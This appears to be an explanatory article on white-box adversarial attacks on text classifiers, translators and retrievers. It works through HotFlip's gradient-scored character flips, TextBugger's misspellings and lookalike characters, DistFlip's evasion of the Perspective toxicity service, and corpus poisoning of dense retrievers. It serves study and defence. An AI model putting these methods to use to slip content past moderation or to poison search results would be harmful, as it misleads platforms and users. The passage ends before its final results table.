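# White-box attacks on text models: gradient-guided edits, embedding manipulation and lookalike characters

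## What is a white-box attack on a text model, and why is text hard to attack?

In a white-box attack on a text model, someone who can read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) alters its input to try to make it err. The altered input counts as an adversarial example if a person would still read it correctly. Researchers have misled spam filters, news classifiers, translation systems and question-answering systems with small edits. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of such attacks, gives a typical example. A sentiment classifier rates the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the classifier rates the phrase as negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

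### From letters to a loss

The phrase starts as 32 characters. A program called a tokenizer splits them into tokens, the units a model reads. A token may be a character, a word or a piece of a word. Suppose here that each of the five words is one token. The tokenizer then finds each token's position in a fixed vocabulary. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used a vocabulary of 10,000 frequent words for an early classifier of film reviews, with one shared placeholder, an unknown token, for everything else. If "perfect" were entry 4,127 in such a vocabulary, its one-hot vector would be a long list of zeros with a single 1 at position 4,127.

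One-hot vectors hold no information about meaning, since "perfect" is as far from "spotless" as it is from "awful". The model's first layer therefore replaces each one-hot vector with an embedding, a shorter list of numbers learned in training. Papernot's classifier used 128 numbers per word. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per vocabulary item, and multiplying a one-hot vector by this table selects that item's row.

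The later layers combine the five embeddings and produce a logit, or raw score, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(positive) = exp(z_positive) / [exp(z_positive) + exp(z_negative)]

A probability of 99% means that the positive logit exceeds the negative one by about 4.6. The loss J measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label. Classifiers commonly use J = −ln p(correct label), which is about 0.01 for the original phrase. After the swap, the probability of "positive" is at most 0.5%, so the loss is at least 5.3. An attacker who wants any wrong answer looks for edits that increase the loss.

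Everything between the embeddings and the loss is arithmetic on continuous numbers, so calculus applies to it. The gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the loss changes when someone nudges that number. If the rate for one coordinate of an embedding is 0.5, raising the coordinate by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. One pass forward through the network and one pass back yield the rate for every input number at once. For a small change δ to the input x, this gives a first-order estimate of the new loss:

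J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇ₓJ · δ

The estimate is good close to x and can fail badly further away.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access means having the model's architecture and weights, both of which the backward pass requires. An attacker with score access sees only the logits or probabilities returned for each submitted text. They can still measure the exact effect of any single edit, for example by deleting "Perfect", resubmitting the phrase and checking how far the positive probability falls. But each measurement requires a query, and according to *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020), one score-based attack needed more than 2,000 queries on average to produce a single adversarial example.

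With strict black-box access, the attacker sees only the final label. Most edits don't change the label, so the attacker cannot tell a useless edit from one that nearly worked. The attacker can instead train a substitute model, attack it with gradients, and hope the result transfers to the real target. Zang and colleagues also describe "blind" attacks, which use no information about the target and make random misspellings or add sentences. These succeed much less often.

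The labels for these levels are not standard. Zang and colleagues call score, label-only and blind attacks all "black-box", and the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also counts an attacker who sees logits as black-box. By contrast, *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) lists white-box, score-based and decision-based attacks as separate categories. Khan and P (2026) still use the term loosely in *Antares-Smaug*. They describe all their attacks on a decision model called Laya as black-box, although their strongest attacker tries many strings on each item and uses the output probabilities to keep the best one.

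"Grey-box" is used even less consistently. In one passage, NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers who know both the training data and the model. It calls an attacker who has only the model and its parameters "gray-box". Its later passage on white-box evasion, however, requires knowledge of only the architecture and parameters. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) uses "grey-box" for an attack that needs the target classifier while training a separate text-generating model, but can then run without it. Because these labels vary, two "black-box" success rates are comparable only if both attackers saw the same outputs.

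White-box access is realistic for Laya and many other models, because their weights are public and anyone who downloads them can compute gradients. Zang and colleagues think white-box access is mostly unrealistic, because outsiders rarely know even the architecture of a deployed model. NIST gives the usual reply, that white-box attacks test a system against the worst case.

### Why text resists small changes

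Attacks on image classifiers show what text attackers lack. A standard method, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input number by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓJ)

The estimated rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A 224 × 224 colour image holds 150,528 numbers, so many tiny rises add up to a large one even though no pixel changes visibly.

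Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a letter by a small amount. If letters are represented as one-hot vectors, a small step from "a" towards "b" gives a vector with 0.99 in one position and 0.01 in another, which does not correspond to any character. Embeddings are continuous, so an attacker can compute a small change to one, but *Elephant in the Room* points out that the changed embedding may not belong to any valid word. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) gives this discreteness as the reason why image methods do not apply directly to text. The attacker has to jump from one vocabulary item to another, and first-order estimates are least reliable for jumps that large.

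Text is also hard to attack because an edit should preserve meaning, and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) lists the difficulty of defining that constraint alongside discreteness. For images, a cap on ε works reasonably well as a test of whether two images look the same. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why such measures fail for text. Counting changed words treats "good" to "great" and "good" to "bad" as equally small edits. Measuring the distance between word vectors fails when an altered word is missing from the vocabulary, because it then has no vector. A model that changes its answer when "good" becomes "bad" has also made no error. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) use this example in *HotFlip*, a method for choosing edits by gradient, and say they would expect a different label.

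Attackers therefore have to balance how noticeable an edit is against how much it changes the meaning. Readers can see a misspelling but can usually still work out what was meant, whereas a synonym looks natural but may change the meaning. Homoglyphs, characters that look like others but have different Unicode numbers, come closest to the invisible edits possible in images.

### The parts of an attack

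Morris and colleagues found that they could rebuild 16 published attacks from four kinds of component.

The goal function determines whether an attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack on a classifier, any wrong label counts as success, so the attacker tries to raise the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, and the attacker tries to lower the loss on that label. The two goals are the same when there are only two classes. Attacks on translation models have more varied goals. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that changes a temperature in an English sentence by two degrees Fahrenheit so that the German translation contains "22°C", a figure the attacker chose in advance.

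The transformation is the set of allowed edits, such as swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a word from a thesaurus. Constraints then rule out candidates that differ too much from the original, for example by requiring the same part of speech or a minimum similarity between numerical summaries of the two sentences. Roth and colleagues note that the temperature example would fail a strict constraint, because 102 degrees and 100 degrees are different temperatures.

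The remaining problem is search. If every word in a 71-word review has ten permitted substitutes, there are 11^71 possible versions, or roughly 10^74. No attacker can try them all, so the search method matters. Greedy methods make the best single edit they can find, then repeat. Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once, and genetic algorithms recombine the more promising candidates.

TextFooler, the attack behind the "Spotless" example, shows how the components fit together. It counts any wrong label as a success, replaces words with near neighbours in a specially adjusted embedding space, checks part of speech and similarity, and edits words in order of their influence on the output. Half of the 16 attacks in Morris's table use this kind of search. Only one of the 16, the word-level version of HotFlip, takes its replacements from a gradient, so much of the literature on attacking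 text has relied only on the model's output scores.

An edit budget limits how much the attacker may change. Under a budget of 10% of characters, at most three of the 32 characters in "Perfect performance by the actor" may differ. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, but papers calculate it with different denominators. Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 48 of those 60. Khan and P count only items that the model gets right when unaltered, which gives 80%. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides wrong predictions by all adversarial examples, which gives 88% if the attacker altered all 100 reviews and the 40 original errors stayed errors. Accuracy under attack, another common measure, is 12% in both cases.

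### From spam filters to recurrent networks

Earlier work on spam already had these components. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied a naive Bayes filter, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. In a linear model like this, the gradient is the list of weights, and the first-order estimate is exact. They assumed a spammer who knew every weight and could make 20 word changes per message. If each added word counts equally toward that limit, the spammer's best plan is to add the most legitimate-looking words first, which is a greedy strategy.

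On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before any attack. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms. A second filter, which accounted for the spammer's best strategy, missed 93 under the added-word attack and 164 under the synonym attack. This improvement depended on the defender knowing the spammer's costs and methods.

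Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and gave their attacker only spam-or-not answers. Their proofs contain an early version of the discreteness problem. When features are continuous, an attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter by altering one well-chosen feature, using a manageable number of queries. When features are yes-or-no, like the presence of a word, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time solution is known. They still found an algorithm that never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes count equally. Against filters trained on Hotmail messages, it needed a median of 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from about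 9,000 to 261,000. These medians exclude runs in which the attack never found a usable starting point, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

A companion study, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how much feedback helps an attacker. An attacker who could send test messages got half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words. Without feedback, the attacker needed up to 150 well-chosen words, and random dictionary words made messages look more like spam.

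Gradient-based attacks on neural networks followed in 2013, mainly on images. Papernot and colleagues applied them to text using a recurrent network, which processes a review word by word and passes a running state from each step to the next. They wrote out this loop as a chain of separate steps so that they could differentiate through it. For a chosen word, they used the gradient to find whether each of the 128 embedding coordinates should go up or down to weaken the current prediction. Only a finite set of embeddings belongs to real words, so they searched the vocabulary for the word whose embedding differed from the original's in the directions that best matched the gradient's. They substituted that word and repeated the process until the label changed.

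Papernot and colleagues made the network misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about 9 words in an average review of 71. The model was not strong, classifying only 78% of unaltered test reviews correctly. The method also did not constrain grammar or meaning, a problem they left to future work. In one negative review, it replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent", which leaves the complaint intact but would puzzle any reader. Their matching rule used only the signs of the gradient, so it ignored how steep the gradient was along each coordinate.

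## How does a gradient choose which letter to change?

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip for classifiers that read text letter by letter. It uses the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign. After one forward and one backward pass, an attacker can estimate the effect of every possible one-letter change and rank the changes.

### Scoring a flip

Replacing a with b at position i lowers the a coordinate of that character's one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises the b coordinate from 0 to 1. HotFlip writes this edit, a "flip", as a vector v with −1 in a's place, +1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else. The altered text is then exactly x + v, and the first-order estimate of the change in loss becomes

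J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇ₓJ · v = gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

where gᵢ(b) is the gradient entry for letter b at position i. Only two terms of the dot product are non-zero, so scoring a flip takes one subtraction.

The gradient has an entry for b even when the text has an a at that position, because raising b's coordinate slightly would mix a little of b's embedding into what the later layers receive. The entry gᵢ(b) is the dot product of b's embedding with the gradient at the embedding layer. One matrix multiplication gives the entries for the whole alphabet.

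Suppose the alphabet has three letters, a, b and c. At position 2 the letter is a, and the gradient entries are 0.2 for a, 0.9 for b and −0.1 for c. At position 5 the letter is c, and the entries are 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and −0.4 for c.

| Position | Flip | Calculation | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a → b | 0.9 − 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | a → c | −0.1 − 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 5 | c → a | 0.5 − (−0.4) | 0.9 |
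| 5 | c → b | 0.3 − (−0.4) | 0.7 |

HotFlip picks c → a at position 5. The largest entry belongs to b at position 2, but that flip removes an a with a positive entry, which lowers the estimate by 0.2. At position 5, the c has a negative entry, so removing it raises the estimate.

### Why the true change can differ

The estimate assumes that the slope at the original text holds all the way to the altered one. A more exact expansion adds a term for curvature:

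J(x + v) − J(x) = ∇ₓJ · v + ½ vᵀHv + …

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. If the curvature term in the example were −0.7 for c → a at position 5 and +0.1 for a → b at position 2, and the later terms were negligible, the true rises would be 0.2 and 0.8, so HotFlip would have chosen the flip with the smaller rise. Smaller steps would make the curvature term negligible, but they aren't possible because every flip has length √2.

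The classifier's confidence also distorts the estimate. With two classes, the loss is J = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other one. Its slope with respect to m is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. At 99% confidence the slope is only −0.01, so an edit that lowers m by 10 has an estimated effect of 0.1, while the loss actually rises by about 5.4. This error does less harm than its size suggests because the factor 1 − p multiplies every estimate for a given text equally and so doesn't change their order, although curvature inside the network can.

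In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) compared estimated and true changes for a German-to-English translation model. They applied the best-scoring flip to every word of each test sentence and added up the estimates. The rank correlation between estimated and true rises was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The estimates also varied less than the true values. But this test ranks different sentences, whereas an attacker needs to rank different edits to the same sentence.

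*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) tested that harder task on dense retrievers, search systems that match queries to passages by comparing their embeddings. Each edit replaced a whole token with another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The gradient identified the best replacement 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. That is far better than chance, but the gradient is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice.

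### Insertions and deletions

An insertion shifts every later letter of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a chain of flips. Turning "cat" into "cart" flips t to r at position 3 and flips the blank padding at position 4 to t. In general, inserting b at position j has the estimated effect

gⱼ(b) − gⱼ(a) + Σₖ₍ₖ>ⱼ₎ [gₖ(letter moving in) − gₖ(letter moving out)]

where a is the letter that stood at position j. A deletion is a similar chain in which letters move to the left.

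Longer chains add up more terms, which could give them an advantage. HotFlip therefore divides each total by the length of its edit vector. The vector for a chain of N flips has N entries of −1 and N of +1, so its length is √(2N). If the two flips in "cart" had estimates of 0.8 and 0.4, the insertion would score 1.2 / √4 = 0.6. A single flip estimated at 0.9 would score 0.9 / √2 ≈ 0.64 and rank higher, despite its smaller total. In his doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input* (2018), Ebrahimi reports that this normalisation made little difference in practice.

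### Searching for several edits

One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search. At each step, the attacker runs one forward and one backward pass on each altered text kept from the previous step, scores all possible next edits, and keeps the best b results overall.

A gradient-guided beam search of width b takes on the order of br forward passes, and as many backward passes, to make r edits. An exact search with the same beam would run the model on every candidate at every step, which takes on the order of brL|V| forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| letters. With b = 10, r = 5, L = 200 and |V| = 70, the gradient search needs about 50 forward passes and the exact search about 700,000.

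The original HotFlip ranks a sequence of edits by adding up the estimated change in loss from each edit, with each estimate computed after the previous edit is applied. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced all but the last estimate with the true loss after the earlier edits, which the forward pass had already computed. This limited the estimation error to the newest edit, and the attack worked better.

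Ebrahimi also measured how much an attacker loses by relying on gradients. On a sample of news sentences averaging 44 characters, he compared an exact search with a beam of 5 to a gradient search with a beam of 10. Both eventually misled the classifier on every sentence, but the exact search did so with a single flip on 59% of them, compared with 34% for the gradient search. The gradient search therefore missed a one-letter attack on about a quarter of the sentences.

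The gradient search needed about one more flip on average than the exact search but ran 90 times faster. One-flip attacks took 0.11 seconds instead of 10.3, and attacks needing three or more flips took 2.7 seconds instead of almost 12 minutes. When Ebrahimi cut the gradient beam to 5, the speed-up rose to 400 times, but a few attacks failed.

### Checking the gradient's shortlist

An attacker can combine the two methods by using the gradient to shortlist candidates and running the model on only those. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the shortlist in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They selected 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages at random and tried to replace each one with a token that raised the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The average loss was 3.92 on unaltered text. It rose to 8.91 when they tried only the gradient's top choice for each token, and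 to 11.65 when they tried the top 100. Each extra candidate added 0.22 to the loss between 1 and 5 candidates, but only 0.01 between 50 and 100.

Random replacements gave a loss of 8.52, so the gradient's top choice alone was barely better than chance. This comparison is inexact because the attack kept the original token if the proposed replacement did not raise the loss, so it may have changed fewer tokens than the random baseline. With a shortlist of 50 candidates, the attack raised the loss more than random replacement at the same positions on all six models tested, four versions of GPT-2 and two of the newer Qwen2.5. The replacements did not have to preserve meaning, so the experiment tests the gradient's estimate but does not produce adversarial examples that a person would read correctly.

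Checking candidates uses up some of the computing time that gradients save. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran an attack that builds a passage to appear in the results of many searches. The attack makes up to 5,000 attempts to improve a 50-token passage and checks 100 candidates each time. The original program took about four hours per passage and computed a separate gradient for every query. Li and colleagues cut the time to 15 minutes by averaging the query embeddings beforehand and processing the candidates in batches.

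The usual method picks one position at random and considers its 150 highest-scoring tokens, whereas Su and colleagues consider the top five at each of 30 positions, because the best candidates tend to rank near the top at every position. Against a retriever called ANCE, a single passage planted with their method reached the top 20 results for 81% of test queries, up from 66% with HotFlip. These figures come from collections of 10,000 passages. When Li and colleagues attacked ANCE in the full collection of 2.7 million, one HotFlip passage reached the top 20 for 1% of queries.

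The first-order rule remains in use because vocabularies are large. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes a way to plant misleading documents in collections that language models search, and uses the rule because exact scoring would need one forward pass per vocabulary token. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the rule defensively, to choose the token replacements in a model's written reasoning that would most harm another model trained on a copy of that reasoning.

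A model's developer can also deliberately make the gradient misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier altered so that its gradients point to the first word of the input. HotFlip typically wasted its first edit on that word, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it. The attack needed one replacement for 31.7% of inputs to the original classifier and two for 31.4% of inputs to the altered one.

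### Results on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of short news items labelled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Their classifier was a CharCNN-LSTM, which uses convolutional filters that respond to short patterns of letters to build a vector for each word. A recurrent network then processes the vectors in order. The attacker used a beam of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters. To avoid changing the meaning, no edit could turn a word into another word in the vocabulary.

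An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave a wrong label with confidence at or above a set threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of items. At 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of characters, or about eight in a 200-character item. Greedy search was less effective, especially at high thresholds. Readers classified the altered items almost as accurately as the originals.

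In an item about the 100th birthday of the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in World to 95% in Science/Technology. Changing "township" to "townshiq" left the label at World, with 52% confidence. Both edits are equally easy to overlook, so the results differed because of which letter was changed. The classifier's low starting confidence also made the label easy to change.

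The baseline, a black-box attacker that changed letters at random and queried the classifier, did far worse than HotFlip. In Ebrahimi's dissertation, it succeeded on only 2.7% of items at the 0.5 threshold. When he ran the beam search with random numbers in place of the gradients, success rose only to 6.2%. Nearly all of HotFlip's advantage on this task therefore came from the gradient.

Flips made up about 80% of the attacker's edits, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. When Ebrahimi allowed only one kind of edit on items of up to 25 words, flips misled the classifier on 99% of the items it had labelled correctly, insertions on 83% and deletions on 79%. A flip lets the attacker choose both the position and the new letter, while a deletion lets the attacker choose only the position, because the rest of the word determines which letters move.

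The low cost of the attack also let Ebrahimi and colleagues generate altered texts during training, as a defence.

### Why one letter moves a word so far

To see what an edit does inside the classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the classifier's vectors for misspelled words and looked up the real words with the most similar vectors.

| Original | Altered | Nearest words to the altered form |
|---|---|---|
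| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, coral, morals |
| actor | actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

The original word was not among the five nearest in any of these cases. A model that reads whole words would replace "llps" with the unknown token and lose the word. A character-level model computes a vector for any string of letters, and Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this packs its vectors more densely, so a misspelling can land close to an unrelated real word. Their filters were six characters wide, so one filter could cover all of "Alps", and changing one letter altered the entire pattern. Deletions tended to do less damage, since forms like "actr" keep a recognisable beginning and stay near related words.

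These examples were chosen to illustrate the effect. For broader evidence, Ebrahimi averaged the distance between the vectors of original and altered words. HotFlip's edits moved the vectors much further than random edits did, both right after the filters and in the next stage of the network.

### Replacing whole words

The same subtraction works for a model that takes words as input, where the gradient is used to score every possible replacement in the vocabulary. The main difficulty is then finding a replacement that preserves the meaning.

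Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level classifier of film reviews under three constraints:

- The embeddings of the two words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
- The attacker could not replace very common words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another form of the same word.

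With one or two replacements per review, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In some of these, a stronger compliment made a negative review look positive. For instance, the attack changed "good" to "terrific" in a sentence that praised only a film's title.

Papernot's attack had no such constraints, usually replaced more words, and succeeded on every review. The 2% therefore reflects the strict constraints and the small number of replacements as much as any robustness in the classifier. It is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and looser definitions of "similar" would allow more attacks.

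### From wrong labels to wrong translations

In 2017, Facebook's translation system translated the Arabic for "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had mistaken one word for another that differs by one character. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite this case as a reason to extend HotFlip to character-level translation. They attacked models that translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, and added a fourth type of edit, swapping two neighbouring letters.

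Their simplest attack changed every word once and aimed only to make the translation worse. They measured quality with BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The French model scored 37.5 on clean text, though with a slightly more thorough decoding method than the attack used. Gradient-chosen flips reduced its score to 4.3, and random flips reduced it to 7.0. For German, random swaps did slightly more damage, reducing the score to 4.7, compared with 4.9 for gradient-chosen swaps. Choosing the letter carefully adds little when almost any misspelling in every word ruins the output.

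Gradients helped more when the attacker wanted a specific error. In a "controlled" attack, the attacker tried to remove one word from the translation and leave the rest intact, by maximising the loss on that word alone, J(x, y_t), instead of the loss on the full sentence. For French, successful attacks needed an average of 1.9 character changes with gradients and 7.7 with random edits. Gradients also cut the average number of queries from 8,900 to 2,300, but the two methods took about as long because the gradient attack also had to run backward passes and sort the results. The counts of character changes include every attack that removed the word, even if it spoiled the rest of the translation.

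A "targeted" attack also had to put a chosen word in the original's place, so the attacker minimised the loss on the new word. This was much harder. Success was most common when the new word was the model's second choice, and more than ten times rarer when it was the hundredth. One successful attack changed "competition" to "throwaway" in the translation, but it scrambled the German word for "competition" so badly that no reader could recognise it. It was therefore not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

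In a separate experiment on European Parliament text and news, Ebrahimi found that 60% of successful attacks changed only one character. Changing "Buches", a German form of "book", to "Bnches" made the model translate a newly bought book as a newly bought "pot".

### Attacking without the target's gradients

HotFlip starts from scratch on every new text and needs the model's weights each time. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, trained a second network, DistFlip, to imitate HotFlip's choices. The classifier they attacked was trained to detect toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier's probability of "toxic" fell below 15%, and recorded every flip. Each flip became a training example, with the text before the flip as input and the position and new letter as the answer. DistFlip learned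 from between 46,000 and 64,000 examples, depending on the version.

Once trained, DistFlip chooses a flip in 12 milliseconds without using gradients or queries. The strongest version, DistFlip+, learned from HotFlip+, a slower search that uses forward passes to check many candidate flips picked using the gradient. The table shows how many flips each method needed to change the original classifier's label. The third column excludes the roughly 15% of comments that consisted mostly of repeated profanities, because these take many flips to hide.

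| Method | Average flips | Average flips, other 85% of comments | Time per attack, relative to DistFlip+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+ | 3.2 | 1.66 | 108 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 38.6 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 19.4 |
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 1 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not reported |

DistFlip+ comes close to ordinary HotFlip in quality and runs 19 to 39 times faster. Gil and colleagues also tried flipping the letter with the highest attention weight in the classifier, since attention is often taken as a sign of importance. This method needed 70.6 flips on average, more than random flipping, so attention was a poor guide to which letter to flip.

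They then attacked Google's Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service whose model is not public. They altered 136 toxic comments with DistFlip+ until their own classifier no longer rated them toxic, then submitted the altered comments to Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.9 to 0.67, after an average of five flips per comment. The label changed from "toxic" to "uncertain" or "non-toxic" for 42% of the comments, though some of these changes were modest because "uncertain" covers scores from 0.3 to 0.7. In a separate test of a weaker version of DistFlip, annotators rated 87.6% of altered toxic comments as toxic, against 89.8% of unaltered ones.

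Attacks transferred less well in other tests. When Ebrahimi gave HotFlip's altered news items to a different character-level classifier, its error rate rose from 9.1% to 12.2%, while random changes raised it to 9.6%. Li and colleagues also found that HotFlip passages built for one retriever worked poorly on others. Attacks on toxicity classifiers may transfer more easily because the label often depends on a few offensive words, and any model that relies on those words is vulnerable when they are misspelled. In news items, clues to the topic are usually spread throughout the text.

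HotFlip's letter gradients are also poorly suited to most current language models, which read pieces of words. Changing one letter can split a word into entirely different tokens, so the edit no longer corresponds to swapping one coordinate for another in a one-hot vector. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore restrict the letter-gradient method to character-level models and propose a search called Charmer that uses only the model's output scores.

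Charmer first tests each position by putting a space there and measuring the change in loss. It then tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions and keeps the best result. For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, this takes about 1,800 forward passes per edit, compared with about 28,000 for trying every character at every position. On AG's News, Charmer misled BERT, a widely used model that reads word pieces, in 98.5% of cases, with an average of 3.7 character edits.

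## How does an attacker find the words that matter and choose misspellings or synonyms for them?

Most attacks on models that read whole words or word pieces have two stages. The attacker first scores each word by estimating how much it contributes to the model's current output. The attacker then edits the words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, until the model's label changes.

This avoids most of the search. If each word has five possible edits, an attacker who follows the list and changes ten words tests only 50 edits.

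### Two importance scores

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, describe an attack with a white-box and a score-based version. In the white-box version, the importance of word xᵢ is the derivative of the model's confidence in the true class y with respect to that word:

C(xᵢ) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂xᵢ

This derivative is a list of numbers, one per coordinate of the word's embedding. Roth and colleagues note that attackers usually reduce this list to its Euclidean length. If the derivatives were (−0.6, 0.8) for "dull" and (0.03, 0.04) for "film", the lengths would be 1.0 and 0.05, and the attacker would edit "dull" first. The attacker can score every word with one forward and one backward pass. But the length doesn't include the derivative's direction, so it can show that the output is sensitive to a word but not which replacement would help.

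The score-based version needs no gradients. The attacker deletes a word, submits the text again, and measures how far the confidence falls:

C(wⱼ) = F_y(whole text) − F_y(text without wⱼ)

Suppose a classifier labels "It was a dull film" as negative with a confidence of 0.92. Without "dull", the confidence is 0.41, so the word's score is 0.92 − 0.41 = 0.51. Without "film", the confidence is 0.90, so its score is 0.02. The attacker again starts with "dull".

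Deleting a word measures the actual change in the output, whereas the gradient only predicts the effect of a small change to the input. But ranking the words in an n-word text by deletion takes n + 1 queries. Roth and colleagues report that when Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared gradient ranking with several ways of removing or masking words, the attacks performed about equally well and gradient ranking took less computation.

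Deletion scores can also be too low for words that duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier labels "It was a dull, boring film" negative with 0.97 confidence, which falls to 0.94 without "dull", 0.95 without "boring" and 0.45 without both. The two words score only 0.03 and 0.02, although removing both changes the label. An attacker who ranks the words only once, as TextBugger does within each sentence, would underrate both. Rescoring the remaining words after each edit would reveal the second word's importance, but it takes more queries.

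### How TextBugger edits a word

TextBugger has five kinds of edit, which Li, Ji and colleagues call "bugs".

| Edit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside a word of fewer than six letters | weak → wea k |
| Delete | Remove a letter other than the first or last | foolish → folish |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring inner letters in a word of more than four letters | foolish → fooilsh |
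| Substitute a character | Use a lookalike, such as 0 for o, 1 for l or @ for a, or a neighbouring key | foolish → fo0lish |
| Substitute a word | Use one of the five nearest words in an embedding space | foolish → silly |

The lookalikes in this table are ordinary keyboard characters. Inserting spaces only into short words reduces the risk of splitting a long word into two real ones.

The attacker tries each applicable edit on the chosen word and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. "Dull" is too short for a swap, so the invented example has four candidates:

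| Edit | Result | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | dul | 0.55 |
| Substitute characters | du11 | 0.60 |
| Insert | d ull | 0.38 |
| Substitute a word | boring | 0.88 |

The attacker chooses "d ull". With only two classes, a confidence of 0.38 in the negative label means the label is now positive, so the attack stops. If "dul" had been the best candidate, the attacker would have kept it and moved on to the next word.

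These confidences come from running the model on each altered text. Even the white-box version of TextBugger uses gradients only to rank words, whereas HotFlip also uses them to choose the replacement.

After each edit, TextBugger checks whether the altered text is still similar enough to the original. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns both texts into vectors, and the attack continues only if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. Otherwise the attack counts as a failure, even if the label has changed.

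### Why a misspelling hides a word

A typical vocabulary holds only a tiny fraction of the almost 12 million possible five-letter strings, so a small misspelling usually turns a known word into the unknown token in a word-level model. That token's embedding carries none of the original word's meaning.

In a strict word-level model, "dul" and "du11" would both become the unknown token and give the same confidence. The invented classifier gives them different confidences because it reads word pieces, and the two misspellings split into different pieces. Vocabularies built from web text can also include common typing errors. The substitution "fo0lish" is a less common typing error than the deletion "folish", so it is more likely to be missing from the vocabulary. Li, Ji and colleagues suggest that this is why character substitution was the most frequent edit in their attacks on IBM Watson and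 Facebook's fastText, two of the classifiers they tested.

Capitalization can matter too. One successful attack on a film review included changing "no" to "No". Li, Ji and colleagues suspect that the model had learned separate embeddings for the two forms.

### How often TextBugger succeeds

Li, Ji and colleagues tested the white-box version on three classifiers: logistic regression (a linear model), a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). The texts were film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, averaging 32 words, and from IMDB, averaging about 216. The table gives attack success rates.

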